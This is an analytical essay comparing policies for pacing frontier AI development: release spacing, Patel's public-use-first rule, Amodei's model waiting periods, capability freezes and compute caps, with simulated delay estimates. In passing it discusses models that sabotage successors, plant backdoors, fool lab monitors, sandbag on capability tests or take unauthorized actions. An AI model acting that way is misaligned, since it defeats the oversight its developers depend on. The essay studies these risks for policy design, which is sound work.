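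The formulas assume that the release schedule does not affect g, but it might. A lab that sells fewer new models may earn less money for research, which would slow it down. But its staff would also spend less time preparing launches and might spend more time on the next model. Nobody has published good evidence on which effect is larger.

### Limiting the size of each step

A regulator could instead cap how much more capable each public model may be than the last. If the cap is S points and a lab's models improve by g points a month, a lab that wants to release everything it builds must release a model at least once every S/g months. With a four-point cap, it would have to release every two months when g is 2 and every month when g is 4. Such a rule would be close to OpenAI's old argument. It would protect people from sudden jumps in capability but would not slow progress, because a faster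 lab could release more often.

A rule has to combine a maximum step with a minimum interval to limit speed. Leicht uses "speed limits" for rules that allow only so much progress at a time. For example, a limit of four points every two months would hold public progress to two points a month. But if the limit applied only to public models, a lab gaining four points a month in-house would see the gap between its internal and public models grow by 24 points in a year. A speed limit therefore has to cover training or internal use to slow the frontier itself.

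*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan that was public by March 2025, proposes a yearly schedule meant to keep a fixed gap between public releases. On 1 January, the regulator would raise the maximum size of a training run, and companies could begin training models whose plans they had registered in advance. The regulator would treat every model submitted by 30 June as if it had arrived at the same time, so finishing early would bring no advantage. It would then test the models for six months and approve the safe ones for sale on 31 December. If no model passed, the regulator would delay the next increase in size. Safety researchers would study each approved generation for a year and use it to design tests for the next.

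This plan deals with the incentive to hurry better than a simple minimum interval does. Its supporters hope it also keeps each step small enough for tests designed on one generation to work on the next. But it measures steps by the size of the training run, and a lab can make a model more capable without a larger run. The plan's list of unsolved problems includes post-training improvements and the use of more computing power when a model answers questions. A commenter also pointed out that a lab with a sudden algorithmic breakthrough would be tempted to use the result in-house and never submit it for approval. These worries have grown since early 2025, because models now do a lot of the research that finds such improvements.

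Measuring capability directly would avoid the problem, but capability is hard to measure precisely. As Segreto notes, a model that already scores 90% on a benchmark has little room left to improve, and researchers keep replacing old tests with harder ones. Even METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis. A regulator could probably tell a huge step from a tiny one, but it would have a much harder time defending a four-point limit in court.

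### The strongest models stay inside

The main argument against spacing releases is that the most consequential use of a frontier model may happen inside the lab. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, applies this argument to AI takeover. Suppose a lab lets a model with harmful goals automate its research, and the model builds a more capable successor that shares those goals. The catastrophe might come only after the successor's public release, but the lab would have made the decisive mistake one model generation earlier. Safety checks that apply only at public release would come too late, particularly if the successor is good at appearing safe.

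The post gives other reasons to keep the gap small. Outsiders who can use the best models better understand what is coming, and they can study those models and use them for defence. Public access also keeps a small group from having the strongest capabilities to itself. The post argues that giving a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, misses most of these benefits. It tentatively advises labs not to delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

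This advice has drawbacks, which the post discusses at length. It accepts that holding models back probably reduces misuse over the following weeks and months, but finds the effect over one to five years unclear because defenders also need to practise with strong models. Perhaps the biggest drawback is that rivals can use a public model for their own AI research or train their models on its output, which would speed up the whole field. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh this, and would have released Mythos soon after training. That seems too soon for a model that could break into major operating systems. Giving the people who maintain that software a short head start would do much less harm than letting attackers find the flaws at the same time.

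Some evidence suggests that labs gain from the gap. In a post that Liberty quotes, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote on 5 September that GPT-6 Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He was praising his company's newest model, so his remark is weak evidence of how large the advantage was, but it describes the incentive clearly. While a lab keeps a model to itself, only its own staff can use the model to work faster.

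Releasing Astra closed the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models only briefly, if at all. Three days after Sottiaux's post, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. A group of agents produced the proof using what the company described as a next-generation model significantly more capable than Astra. Liberty asks whether such a private lead grows faster than it spreads to competitors. If each unreleased model helps to build the next, a public release may not bring rivals any closer.

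Labs have other reasons to hold models back. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The clearest case is Anthropic's pause on general releases, disclosed on 30 November. Amodei, quoted by CyberScoop, said the company paused because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models.

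The pause has no fixed length. While it lasts, the company's best public model stays the same, and if the gap grows by two points a month, a three-month pause would add six points. Amodei described the delays as costly. Investors seemed untroubled, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day.

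Anthropic did more to limit the gap in November than in the spring, when it held back only the public release of Mythos Preview. This time it also slowed internal deployment and pretraining, and it was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, according to Nolan. These steps partly meet the condition in *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post also acknowledges that delaying public release might lead a lab to slow its internal work, and Anthropic's November measures are at least consistent with that.

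### Patel's rule: public use first

Two days after Amodei's essay came out, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel proposed a rule to stop labs from keeping their best research models to themselves. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that no lab should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. He offers the rule as an amendment to Amodei's waiting period and would apply it to the whole industry. The AI Futures Project post had suggested a similar sequence months earlier in a footnote, but only for models that can automate all or nearly all AI research.

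The rule can mean a much longer wait than 90 days, because the 90 days start only at public release. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos-class models widely 105 days before the release of Fable 5. Waiting another 90 days would have kept those models out of capabilities research until 7 September 2026, more than six months after staff first got them.

Patel expects four benefits. Labs would learn about alignment from a wide range of real uses, the public and governments would see how capable AI had become, the leading lab would find it harder to concentrate power privately, and competitors might race less. He would still let labs make the public version refuse frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to overtake American labs during the wait.

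He thinks the gap will grow if nobody intervenes. To release a model, a lab has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and train the model for tasks such as making slides that its researchers may not need. As AI begins to replace whole jobs, each release could also bring public anger and a government response. A lab may also stand to make far more money by reaching superintelligence first than by serving today's customers.

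Figures from a leaked investor letter support this account of the incentives. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Patel cites the letter, written by the fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimated that Anthropic's own use made up about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power went to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. If these investor's estimates are roughly right, the public already uses less of Anthropic's computing power than the company does, though heavy internal use does not show that a lab is about to stop serving customers.

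Today a lab can keep a strong model private and use it to pull ahead. Under Patel's rule, each week a lab delayed release would also delay the model's use in research by a week. Labs would want to release sooner and more often, which would shrink both L and T, but the same incentive could lead them to cut testing short. Patel says labs should take the time they need to build safeguards, but his rule would reward the lab that spent less time on them, so somebody outside the lab would have to check that the safeguards were good enough.

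Governments can also interrupt public access. *Beware delaying public deployment* recounts that in mid-2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the public deployment of GPT-5.6. Under Patel's rule, blocking a release would automatically keep the model out of research too. Someone worried about RSI might welcome that, but lawmakers should decide whether to give officials that power, and whether the 90 days keep running during a restriction.

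A lab could also obey the rule in name only by releasing a much weaker version of the model it uses in-house. In June, Anthropic changed course after critics objected that it was quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5, Fortune reported. Some differences between the versions are reasonable. Patel, for example, would let Anthropic use Mythos for research as long as Fable, which has more safeguards, was also available to the public. The rule would need a test of how similar the two versions have to be.

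### Would a model fit for research always be fit for the public?

The obvious objection to Patel's rule is that some models may be too easy to misuse to be released at all. In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff at both companies held this view. A determined user might keep rephrasing a request until the model helps make a biological weapon, and the monitors meant to catch this might fail.

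Patel replies that a lab with safeguards this weak has even less justification for using the model to build its successor. He compares doing so to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He doubts that a monitor that cannot catch a model helping someone with a weapon could catch a group of agents poisoning the next model's training data or leaving backdoors in the test environments. He concludes that the problems a lab must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before research use.

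Taken literally, this means that any model safe enough to build its successor is also safe enough for the public, but it is easy to imagine a counterexample. A few hundred vetted researchers under close supervision could, with little danger, use a model that does what its user asks, hides nothing and never exceeds its access. If a lab released the same model to a billion people, some would ask for help with a pathogen, and the model would give it. The "helpful-only" versions that labs keep for testing are similar in this respect.

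The two kinds of use overlap without one containing the other:

| What the lab needs | For public use | For research use |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its filters stop strangers who want weapons or cyberattacks | Essential | Needed mainly against rogue insiders and thieves |
| Rivals cannot easily copy the model's abilities from its answers | Important | Hardly matters while the model stays in-house |
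| The model stays within the access it has | Essential | Essential, and a failure could spread to later models |
| The model does not secretly alter its successor's data, code or tests | Rarely arises | Essential |

Patel could answer, with good reason, that nobody can yet confirm that a real model is as faithful as the imaginary one. When a lab's monitors miss dangerous requests from the public, the lab should become less confident in its other monitors, especially if they rely on the same methods. But filtering public requests and monitoring work inside a lab are very different jobs. A public filter has to judge an enormous number of requests within seconds, and it cannot block many harmless ones without driving customers away. Inside a lab, staff can keep full logs, stop an experiment and spend days on a suspicious change. Their harder problem is that the model may be trying to fool them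 and may know a great deal about how they work.

Anthropic's pause is a real case in which the difference matters. The company said it held back new models because its misuse classifiers were weak. A weak filter for weapons questions is not in itself a sign that a model will tamper with its successor, but Patel's rule would have kept those models from helping to build successors even if Anthropic had excellent evidence that they would not sabotage the work. It is far from clear that Anthropic had such evidence, and the company also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

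A lab would also learn less about research use from a model passing the public test than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia, who finds the proposal convincing overall, doubts that a trouble-free public period is much evidence that a model is safe for RSI. Patel's own plan gives a strong reason for this doubt, because if the public version refuses frontier machine-learning research, 90 days of public use can't show how the model behaves when it does that research. Users might still expose dishonesty or a habit of breaking out of its limits, but they would be unlikely to discover whether it puts backdoors in training programs, since the public version would refuse to write those programs.

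Patel's argument is strongest when a lab withholds a model because it does not trust the model itself. A lab that fears its agents may escape from a customer's computer should not put thousands of them to work on their successor. The argument is weaker when the lab's only concern is misuse by malicious users. The lab might then reasonably use the model in-house, after outside evaluators had confirmed that this was the real reason for withholding it. This exception would have to be narrow, because a lab that wanted to keep its best model private could always cite some possible misuse.

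A rule that puts public use before research use would also change the effect of a fixed release interval. A minimum interval alone leaves a lab free to improve its models in private. But suppose a lab may use a model for research only after it has been public for three months. With releases every T months, the best model it can use for research came out, on average, 3 + T/2 months ago. Lengthening the interval from two months to six would raise that average from four months to six, so researchers would have to use older models and their work would slow.

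## What is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next?

A waiting period keeps a newly trained model out of capabilities research for a set time. Unlike Patel's rule, it leaves the lab free to decide whether and when to release the model. The AI Futures Project calls such a rule a "deployment lag".

### How the wait works

Suppose a lab uses model A in its research and finishes training a better model, B, on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, B may not help to build the next model, C, until 30 April. In the meantime, testers can look for faults in B, customers can use it, and the lab's staff can use it to find security flaws or do safety research. The people working on C keep using A. They can start training C in March, since the rule restricts only what B does. On 30 April they may switch to B without proving that it is safe, unless another rule requires them to.

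The ban has to cover more than writing code. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) defines capabilities research for a related rule that limits the share of computing power a lab may spend on such research. The definition includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any in-house use of a model that supports this work. Under that definition, B could not clean C's training data or mark C's practice answers.

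B could also influence C through its conversations with customers. These contain a lot of text that B wrote, and if the lab trains C on that text, B has helped to build its successor without any researcher asking it to. Dean and Larsen want labs to report such use separately. In their hypothetical report, 2% of a lab's computing power goes to customer use that later feeds into training. A rule that allows sales from the first day would have to bar the lab from adding these conversations to C's training data during the wait.

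Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods absorb some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, so operators can use them to slow the reaction without stopping it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) expect a fairly short delay because research continues during the wait with a model that is only slightly behind.

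### From 14 days to nine months

Amodei's November essay contains two versions of the rule, the longer of which is a proposal for legislation. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei suggests a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models until the wait ended.

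The shorter version is Anthropic's experiment. Häggström quotes Amodei's promise that the company will wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" before applying it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei said the company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times.

The AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer waiting period on 5 August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a rule that would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist with AI research. Nine months is their best guess, and the rule is one of several options in a post they describe as tentative.

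| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's experiment | AI Futures Project's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could lengthen it | 14 days; the company may lengthen it | About nine months |
| Models covered | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that advances the frontier | Every model |
| Barred work | Anything that enhances future frontier models | Research that aims to make future models more capable | All AI research, ideally with exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring |
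| Who must comply | Frontier labs | Anthropic | US companies |
| Earliest research use of Mythos Preview | 25 April to 25 May 2026 | 10 March 2026 | 24 November 2026 |

The last row counts from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, so the dates for the finished model would have been somewhat later.

The public first got a model of Mythos Preview's class, Fable 5, on 9 June. Anthropic could have used Mythos Preview in capabilities research before that date with a wait of 14 or 90 days, but not until more than five months after it with a nine-month wait. Lifland and colleagues expect that under their rule society would generally see each model before it is used to help build the next one, and they count this in the rule's favour. A long enough wait would therefore achieve much of what Patel wants without requiring public release, provided that labs still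 chose to release their models.

A wait of fixed length also keeps the research model further behind when progress is fast, just as a fixed release schedule widens the internal-external gap. Lifland and colleagues like this property because they think the danger comes from fast progress. It might also make the rule easier to agree on, since anyone who doubts that RSI will speed up progress much should expect the rule to be a small burden.

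### A ceiling instead of a delay

A capability freeze sets a maximum capability level instead of a number of days. No model above that level may do capabilities research, however old it is. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), written by two of the same authors under their LessWrong usernames, treats freezes and lags as similar, but their effects diverge over time. Suppose the maximum is 160 points and a lab's best model reaches 162. At first the lab loses the use of two points. If its best model reaches 190 a year later, the research still has to rely on a model of at most 160 points. With a three-month wait, the lab would be using the best model it had three months before.

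A freeze has no end date, so it lasts until somebody raises the ceiling. The most extreme freeze sets the ceiling so low that people have to do all AI research without AI. Lifland and colleagues think that one country could maintain a freeze on its own only if it set the ceiling fairly high, presumably because a low one would give foreign rivals too much time to catch up.

A freeze also depends entirely on measuring capability, which gives labs a reason to make a model look weak. A lab could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research and then use it for AI research anyway. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could catch this by training the model further on such tasks to see whether its scores jump, and by having AI auditors search the lab's research for signs of the deception. Anthropic's models have already outgrown some of the tests in its risk reports, so even an honest lab might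 find it hard to prove whether a model is above or below the capability threshold.

elifland and romeo rate a compute cap, the kind of limit that Dean and Larsen propose, as about equal to or slightly better than a lag or freeze alone. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze matters more later, when models do most of the research.

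### Whose research does the rule cover?

If a lab may sell B but not use it in its own capabilities research, outsiders can do research with a better model than the lab's staff can. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish rules that cover only a lab's internal use from "uniform" rules, which also cover outside users. Anthropic's promise is internal because it concerns only what the company itself does. The AI Futures Project's wording is broad enough to be uniform. In his sentence about the law, Amodei does not specify the user, so legislators could write either kind of rule.

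An internal rule is much easier to apply, but a start-up could use B in March to find a better training method, and the lab could adopt that method in April without breaking the rule. Rivals could also use B in their own research, unless the law made them wait too. A uniform rule would close these gaps, but the lab would have to recognise and refuse customers' requests for help with frontier AI research. Much ordinary machine learning looks similar. A hospital that trains a small model to read X-rays uses many of the same tools as a lab that trains a large one to write code. Labs can try to tell the two apart, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but they will sometimes refuse ordinary requests like the hospital's.

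Another variant sets no fixed length for the wait. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton proposes that labs use only publicly released models for internal research, starting on the day of release. The wait would then last as long as the lab took to release the model. Using a chart in METR's assessment of Anthropic, Brinton calculated that between late February and late September 2026, the company's best internal model scored on average about five points higher than its best public one on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under this rule, Anthropic's researchers would have had to use the weaker public models, or the company would have had to release its models sooner. Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow AI enough by itself.

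### When is a model new?

Every version that sets a number of days must specify when the clock starts. Labs save many checkpoints, or snapshots, during training, and may keep adjusting a model after putting it to use. If the clock starts at the first checkpoint, a lab can save an unfinished model early and let the wait run out before the finished one exists. The California bill would start the clock at the last change to the weights, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A lab that repaired a small fault on day 59 would then have to wait another 60 days, which would tempt some labs to leave the fault alone.

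annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids the problem by giving each checkpoint its own clock. The lab sends an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and the clock starts when the auditor has it. If the lab later changes the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches. Suppose the wait is 14 days and the lab files checkpoints on 1, 8 and 15 March. It can use them from 15, 22 and 29 March. Training never stops, and the lab's working model simply follows two weeks behind.

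This rule is stricter than Amodei's in one way, because during the wait the lab may use a checkpoint only for safety testing. annawang would start with a wait of 10 days and perhaps raise it to 90. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the lab has just trained a repaired one that could counter it, the auditor may grant an emergency exception to use that checkpoint early for that purpose alone. An official body then confirms or revokes the exception.

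A careless definition could also make a model's own training illegal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the training program uses them to adjust the same model, so in a sense every model helps to build its next version. annawang exempts this kind of training. Without the exemption, labs would have to halt training until each checkpoint had completed its wait, so they would save fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the halt, so the next round of training could bring a bigger jump in capability.

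Another problem is that small improvements can add up without triggering a wait. Suppose that "significantly" more capable means at least five points better, and that a lab produces a new model every month that is two points better than the last. If the regulator compares each model with its immediate predecessor, none of them ever has to wait, though after a year the lab's models have gained 24 points. annawang would instead compare each model with the last one that completed its wait. The first two models are two and four points better than that one, so they don't have to wait, but the third is six points better and does. The lab can still gain just under five points without waiting, but any model that exceeds the last one that waited by five or more points must complete its own wait before the lab can use it.

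The AI Futures Project's rule covers every model, so it needs no such line. Lifland also assumes that every model is covered when he estimates the effect of Amodei's proposal, and he calls that assumption generous. Anthropic's wording also leaves unclear whether "the frontier" means the best model that Anthropic has built or the best that any company has built. If it means the second, a lab that had fallen behind could keep training better models without ever having to wait.

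A lab might also train a smaller model, b, on B's answers. Because b would be weaker than B, it might not count as an advance on the frontier, and the lab could use it for research straight away. Yet b could easily be better than A, the model the lab is supposed to be using. Lifland and colleagues see a similar gap in the California bill, which exempts models below a certain size of training run. An alternative definition of a lag, given by elifland and romeo, would help. It lets a lab use any model that is no more capable than those it trained a set number of months ago. A regulator would then compare b with A, regardless of b's size or which model's answers it was trained on. But the rule would again depend on measuring capability, which a plain count of days avoids.

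### Safety research that also raises capability

Much research makes models both safer and more capable. Anthropic's agents, for example, looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A good method would help people control models that know more than they do, but it would also help a lab train strong models on tasks that nobody can grade reliably. It is therefore unclear whether a new model should be allowed to work on this during its wait.

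Anthropic's promise depends on the aim of the research, so it would allow the supervision work. The wording of Amodei's proposed law concerns how a model's work affects future models, and a strict reading could forbid the same experiment. A test based on aims allows more safety research, but it is also easier to abuse, because a lab can describe almost any study of how models learn as safety research.

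Dean and Larsen draw the line strictly, counting work with any benefit for capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that there is no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a lab cannot get large capability gains from the work it classifies as permitted. To check this, they would have labs publish descriptions of perhaps 30 of these projects, picked at random with probability proportional to the computing power each one used.

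Lifland and colleagues would rather rely on publication. A lab could reserve some of its computing power for safety research, publish the results and most of the code, and ban safety research outside that share. A lab that smuggled capabilities research into the reserved share would pay for all of it, while its competitors would also benefit. However, researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the lab's best methods for fear of revealing them, which would make the safety research less useful, so the proposal lets auditors approve some redactions.

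If these exceptions prove too complicated or too easy to exploit, Lifland and colleagues would drop them. That would hardly matter with a 14-day wait, since safety researchers could use the older model for two weeks. With a nine-month wait, the loss would be serious, because safety researchers would have to work without the best available tools while the lab might train several more models.

### What is the time for?

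One reason to wait is to find a model's faults before it can pass them on to its successor. A lab can usually withdraw a faulty model, but if that model has already written training data and test programs for the next one, the lab has to find and undo that work too. According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. Fourteen days is long compared with the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

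Whether 14 days is long enough depends on the kind of problem. A tendency to lie in short conversations might show up within hours. annawang worries more about problems that appear only when many agents work together, tasks run for a long time or a model builds up memories, and expects these to become more common as models improve. In two weeks, testers can watch an agent complete a week-long project and then start another that builds on it. They can run many of these tests in parallel, but they would still miss a problem that first appears in the third month.

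A second reason for a waiting period is that it delays a model with harmful goals from getting the chance to pass them on to its successor. Under the nine-month rule, the lab would have nine months to study the new model while older models, which may be incapable of such sabotage, did the research. If the rule allowed new models to do monitoring, the lab could also have B check A's work on C, so the monitor would be more capable than the model it watches. But a dishonest B could then influence C by overlooking A's mistakes or recommending harmful "corrections", so the monitoring exception would need limits.

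Labs also need practice with waiting periods. Lifland wants a wait longer than 90 days, but he values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as a rehearsal. In August he and his colleagues had already urged companies and the government to try out slowdown rules before they need strict ones. Even a two-week wait requires Anthropic to decide when a model's training has ended, which tools and teams may use it, and what to do with a project that falls between safety and capabilities. Discovering the awkward cases now would be better than discovering them during a wait of many months that rivals and governments are watching closely.

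Häggström finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of RSI and the point where people can no longer stop it. He calculates that the rule would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. This is a strong argument against treating the experiment as a slowdown, but a weaker one against using the two weeks for tests, since finding a single serious fault in time could matter much more than the delay itself.

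### A date is easier to check than a judgement

The obvious weakness of a waiting period is that it ends on a set date whether or not the model is safe. A harmless model has to wait as long as a dangerous one, and the dangerous one may start work when the time is up. Lifland and colleagues raise this problem themselves when they compare simple limits with rules based on risk assessment. If a lab catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself, the lab should withdraw it and keep it out of research until there is a good remedy, rather than let it start a few weeks later. A fixed wait also gives a lab no reward for choosing a safer but more expensive design, because the wait is the same either way.

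They defend simple limits on the grounds that outsiders can check them. To judge how dangerous a model is, assessors have to predict how it will behave in situations that have not yet occurred, and the companies will press them for a favourable answer. A government could also use a vague standard to punish a company it dislikes, and nobody could prove that the judgement was biased. Favouritism is easier to spot with a fixed date, because outsiders only need to know whether the lab used the model before the wait ended, for example on day 40 of 60.

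This reply is good but incomplete, because only the count of days is so clear. Somebody still has to decide whether a model is significantly more capable, when its training ended and whether a given task was capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues expect auditors to manage the last of these with some trial and error. I think the comparison still favours the date, because these questions are mostly about what a lab has done, which records can help to answer, while no record can settle whether a model will one day betray its makers.

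A law could combine the two. Amodei's proposal would require both a wait and risk assessments, and would let an agency extend the wait. annawang also mentions that a wait could end when the lab meets some condition instead of on a set day. For example, a law could always give testers at least 60 days and keep a model that fails its tests out of research for longer.

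## How much time would a waiting period buy?

A 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days, because the lab keeps working with its older model. The size of the delay depends on how much faster the new model would have made the research. The delays add up because the lab has to wait again with each new model. Published estimates put the total delay from the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law at a few months. That is well short of the "extra year or two" that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

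### What a single wait costs

In an invented example, building the next model takes 100 units of research, and a lab completes one unit a day with its old model or two a day with its new one. Without a wait, the lab finishes in 50 days. With a 14-day wait, it completes 14 units with the old model and the other 86 with the new one in 43 days, so it finishes after 57 days, a delay of 7 days. With a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, it completes 75 units with the old model and finishes after 87.5 days, a delay of 37.5 days.

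If v_old and v_new are the lab's speeds with the two models and w is the wait in days, then:

days lost = w × (1 − v_old / v_new)

The formula works only if the wait ends before the research is finished. In the example, the old model could do all the research in 100 days, so even a much longer wait would delay this generation by at most 50 days.

Doubling the speed is a generous assumption, because research needs chips for experiments as well as labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that resembles Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight than compute:

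software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a new model doubles a lab's labour, including the work of AI agents, but the lab has no more chips, research speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. A 14-day wait then delays research by about 4.4 days, and a 75-day wait by about 24 days. If research speed had doubled too, the delays would be 7 and 37.5 days. The shorter a lab is of chips, the less time it loses by keeping its best model out of research.

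Häggström's figure of 84 days for six generations of Claude is an upper limit of sorts, because it amounts to setting v_old to zero. If the old model is half as fast as the new one, six waits delay the lab by 42 days. Häggström chose assumptions in Amodei's favour to show how little delay the promise adds even then, and he thinks six generations may be far too many. He also assumed that the lab builds up no backlog during the wait. In practice, researchers could spend the two weeks preparing experiments for the new model to run on day 15, which would recover some of the lost time.

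### What the simulations find

The most detailed estimates come from the simulation in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). As in Cotra's simpler model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The methods improve as people and AI agents run experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Better AI models supply more research labour, so the methods improve faster and produce still better models. The forecasters represent a waiting period by having the simulated lab do its research with older models while everything else continues.

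Lifland gives median delays for two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is as good at AI research as the best people, so it can automate that research fully. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same simulation to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at virtually everything.

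| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two sets of figures agree well, but both come from the same simulation, and both are wrong if it models AI research incorrectly. Their agreement shows only that the two teams used the simulation in similar ways.

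Lifland's figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and that labs observe the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up. If the rule didn't cover small improvements, it would buy less time. A late start could matter even more. On 9 December, Lifland and colleagues wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median date of May 2027 for SAR, while the rest of the team had medians later that year. If Kokotajlo's date is right, a rule that takes effect in April would be in force for about a month before the first milestone.

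The estimates are also much less exact than a figure like "126 days" suggests. Lifland describes his as medians of wide distributions, so in half of the simulated futures the 60- to 90-day wait delays SAR by less than about two months. Much of the spread comes from poorly known quantities, such as how fast training methods are improving now. The forecasters polled AI researchers about another important input, how strongly that improvement depends on computing power for experiments. Their forecasts have also changed a lot. When they rebuilt the simulation in December 2025, the date for full automation of coding moved back by three to five years, and a year later their medians for the harder SAR milestone were all in 2027. An estimate of a delay may be steadier than an estimate of a date, but it still depends on how fast AI improves once it does most of the research.

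### Why the total can exceed the wait

In the simulation, a 60-day rule delays superintelligence by 126 days, although a single 60-day wait could delay it by at most 60 days. The delay is longer under the rule because the lab is always working with a model that is 60 days out of date, and missing 60 days of progress becomes a bigger handicap as research speeds up.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model doing it, and that capability grows at a steady rate k when there is no wait. With a wait of w days, the research model is less capable than the newest one by a factor of e^(−g × w), where g is the new and slower growth rate. So:

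g = k × e^(−g × w)

Solving this for three rates of progress gives the following doubling times for capability:

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 375 days | 405 days |
| 180 days | 189 days | 218 days |
| 60 days | 69 days | 94 days |

A 60-day wait makes each doubling of capability 11% longer when doubling takes a year, and 56% longer when it takes 60 days. Real progress would not follow such a smooth curve, but the pattern fits Lifland's median estimates. In these, a 60- to 90-day wait adds about two months before SAR arrives and another one and a half to three months between SAR and TED-AI, when research is fastest.

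Longer waits produce more delay, but each extra day adds less. Gould and Bostock's 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as their 14-day wait but produces only 3.4 times the delay. At the 60-day rate of 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a lab would have to wait about 174 days to delay superintelligence by a year. The wait would probably have to be longer than that, since the rate seems to fall as waits get longer. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the year or two he wrote about. An agency might provide that time by lengthening the wait to the AI Futures Project's nine months, which is well above 174 days.

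A one-off delay gains far less time than a repeated one. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the simulation slightly understates the effect. The lab's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so the training run starts with better methods than it would have had in November.

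Amodei, by contrast, made the six-week delay mainly to improve security and alignment, and he calls it "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both views can be right, because six weeks may be a large part of one lab's lead over its rivals and still make almost no difference to when AI becomes dangerous.

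### Limiting computing power instead

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a lab's computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year, about three times the delay that Gould and Bostock find for a 60-day wait. The difference is large enough to take seriously, although the two estimates use slightly different endpoints, and Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

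The lab could still use the other chips for other work. On their website, Dean and Larsen describe a hypothetical lab that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%, a slightly looser limit than the one behind their estimate. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that does little to improve capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. A lab under a cap would have less capable future models than it otherwise would, but it could earn more from the models it already has.

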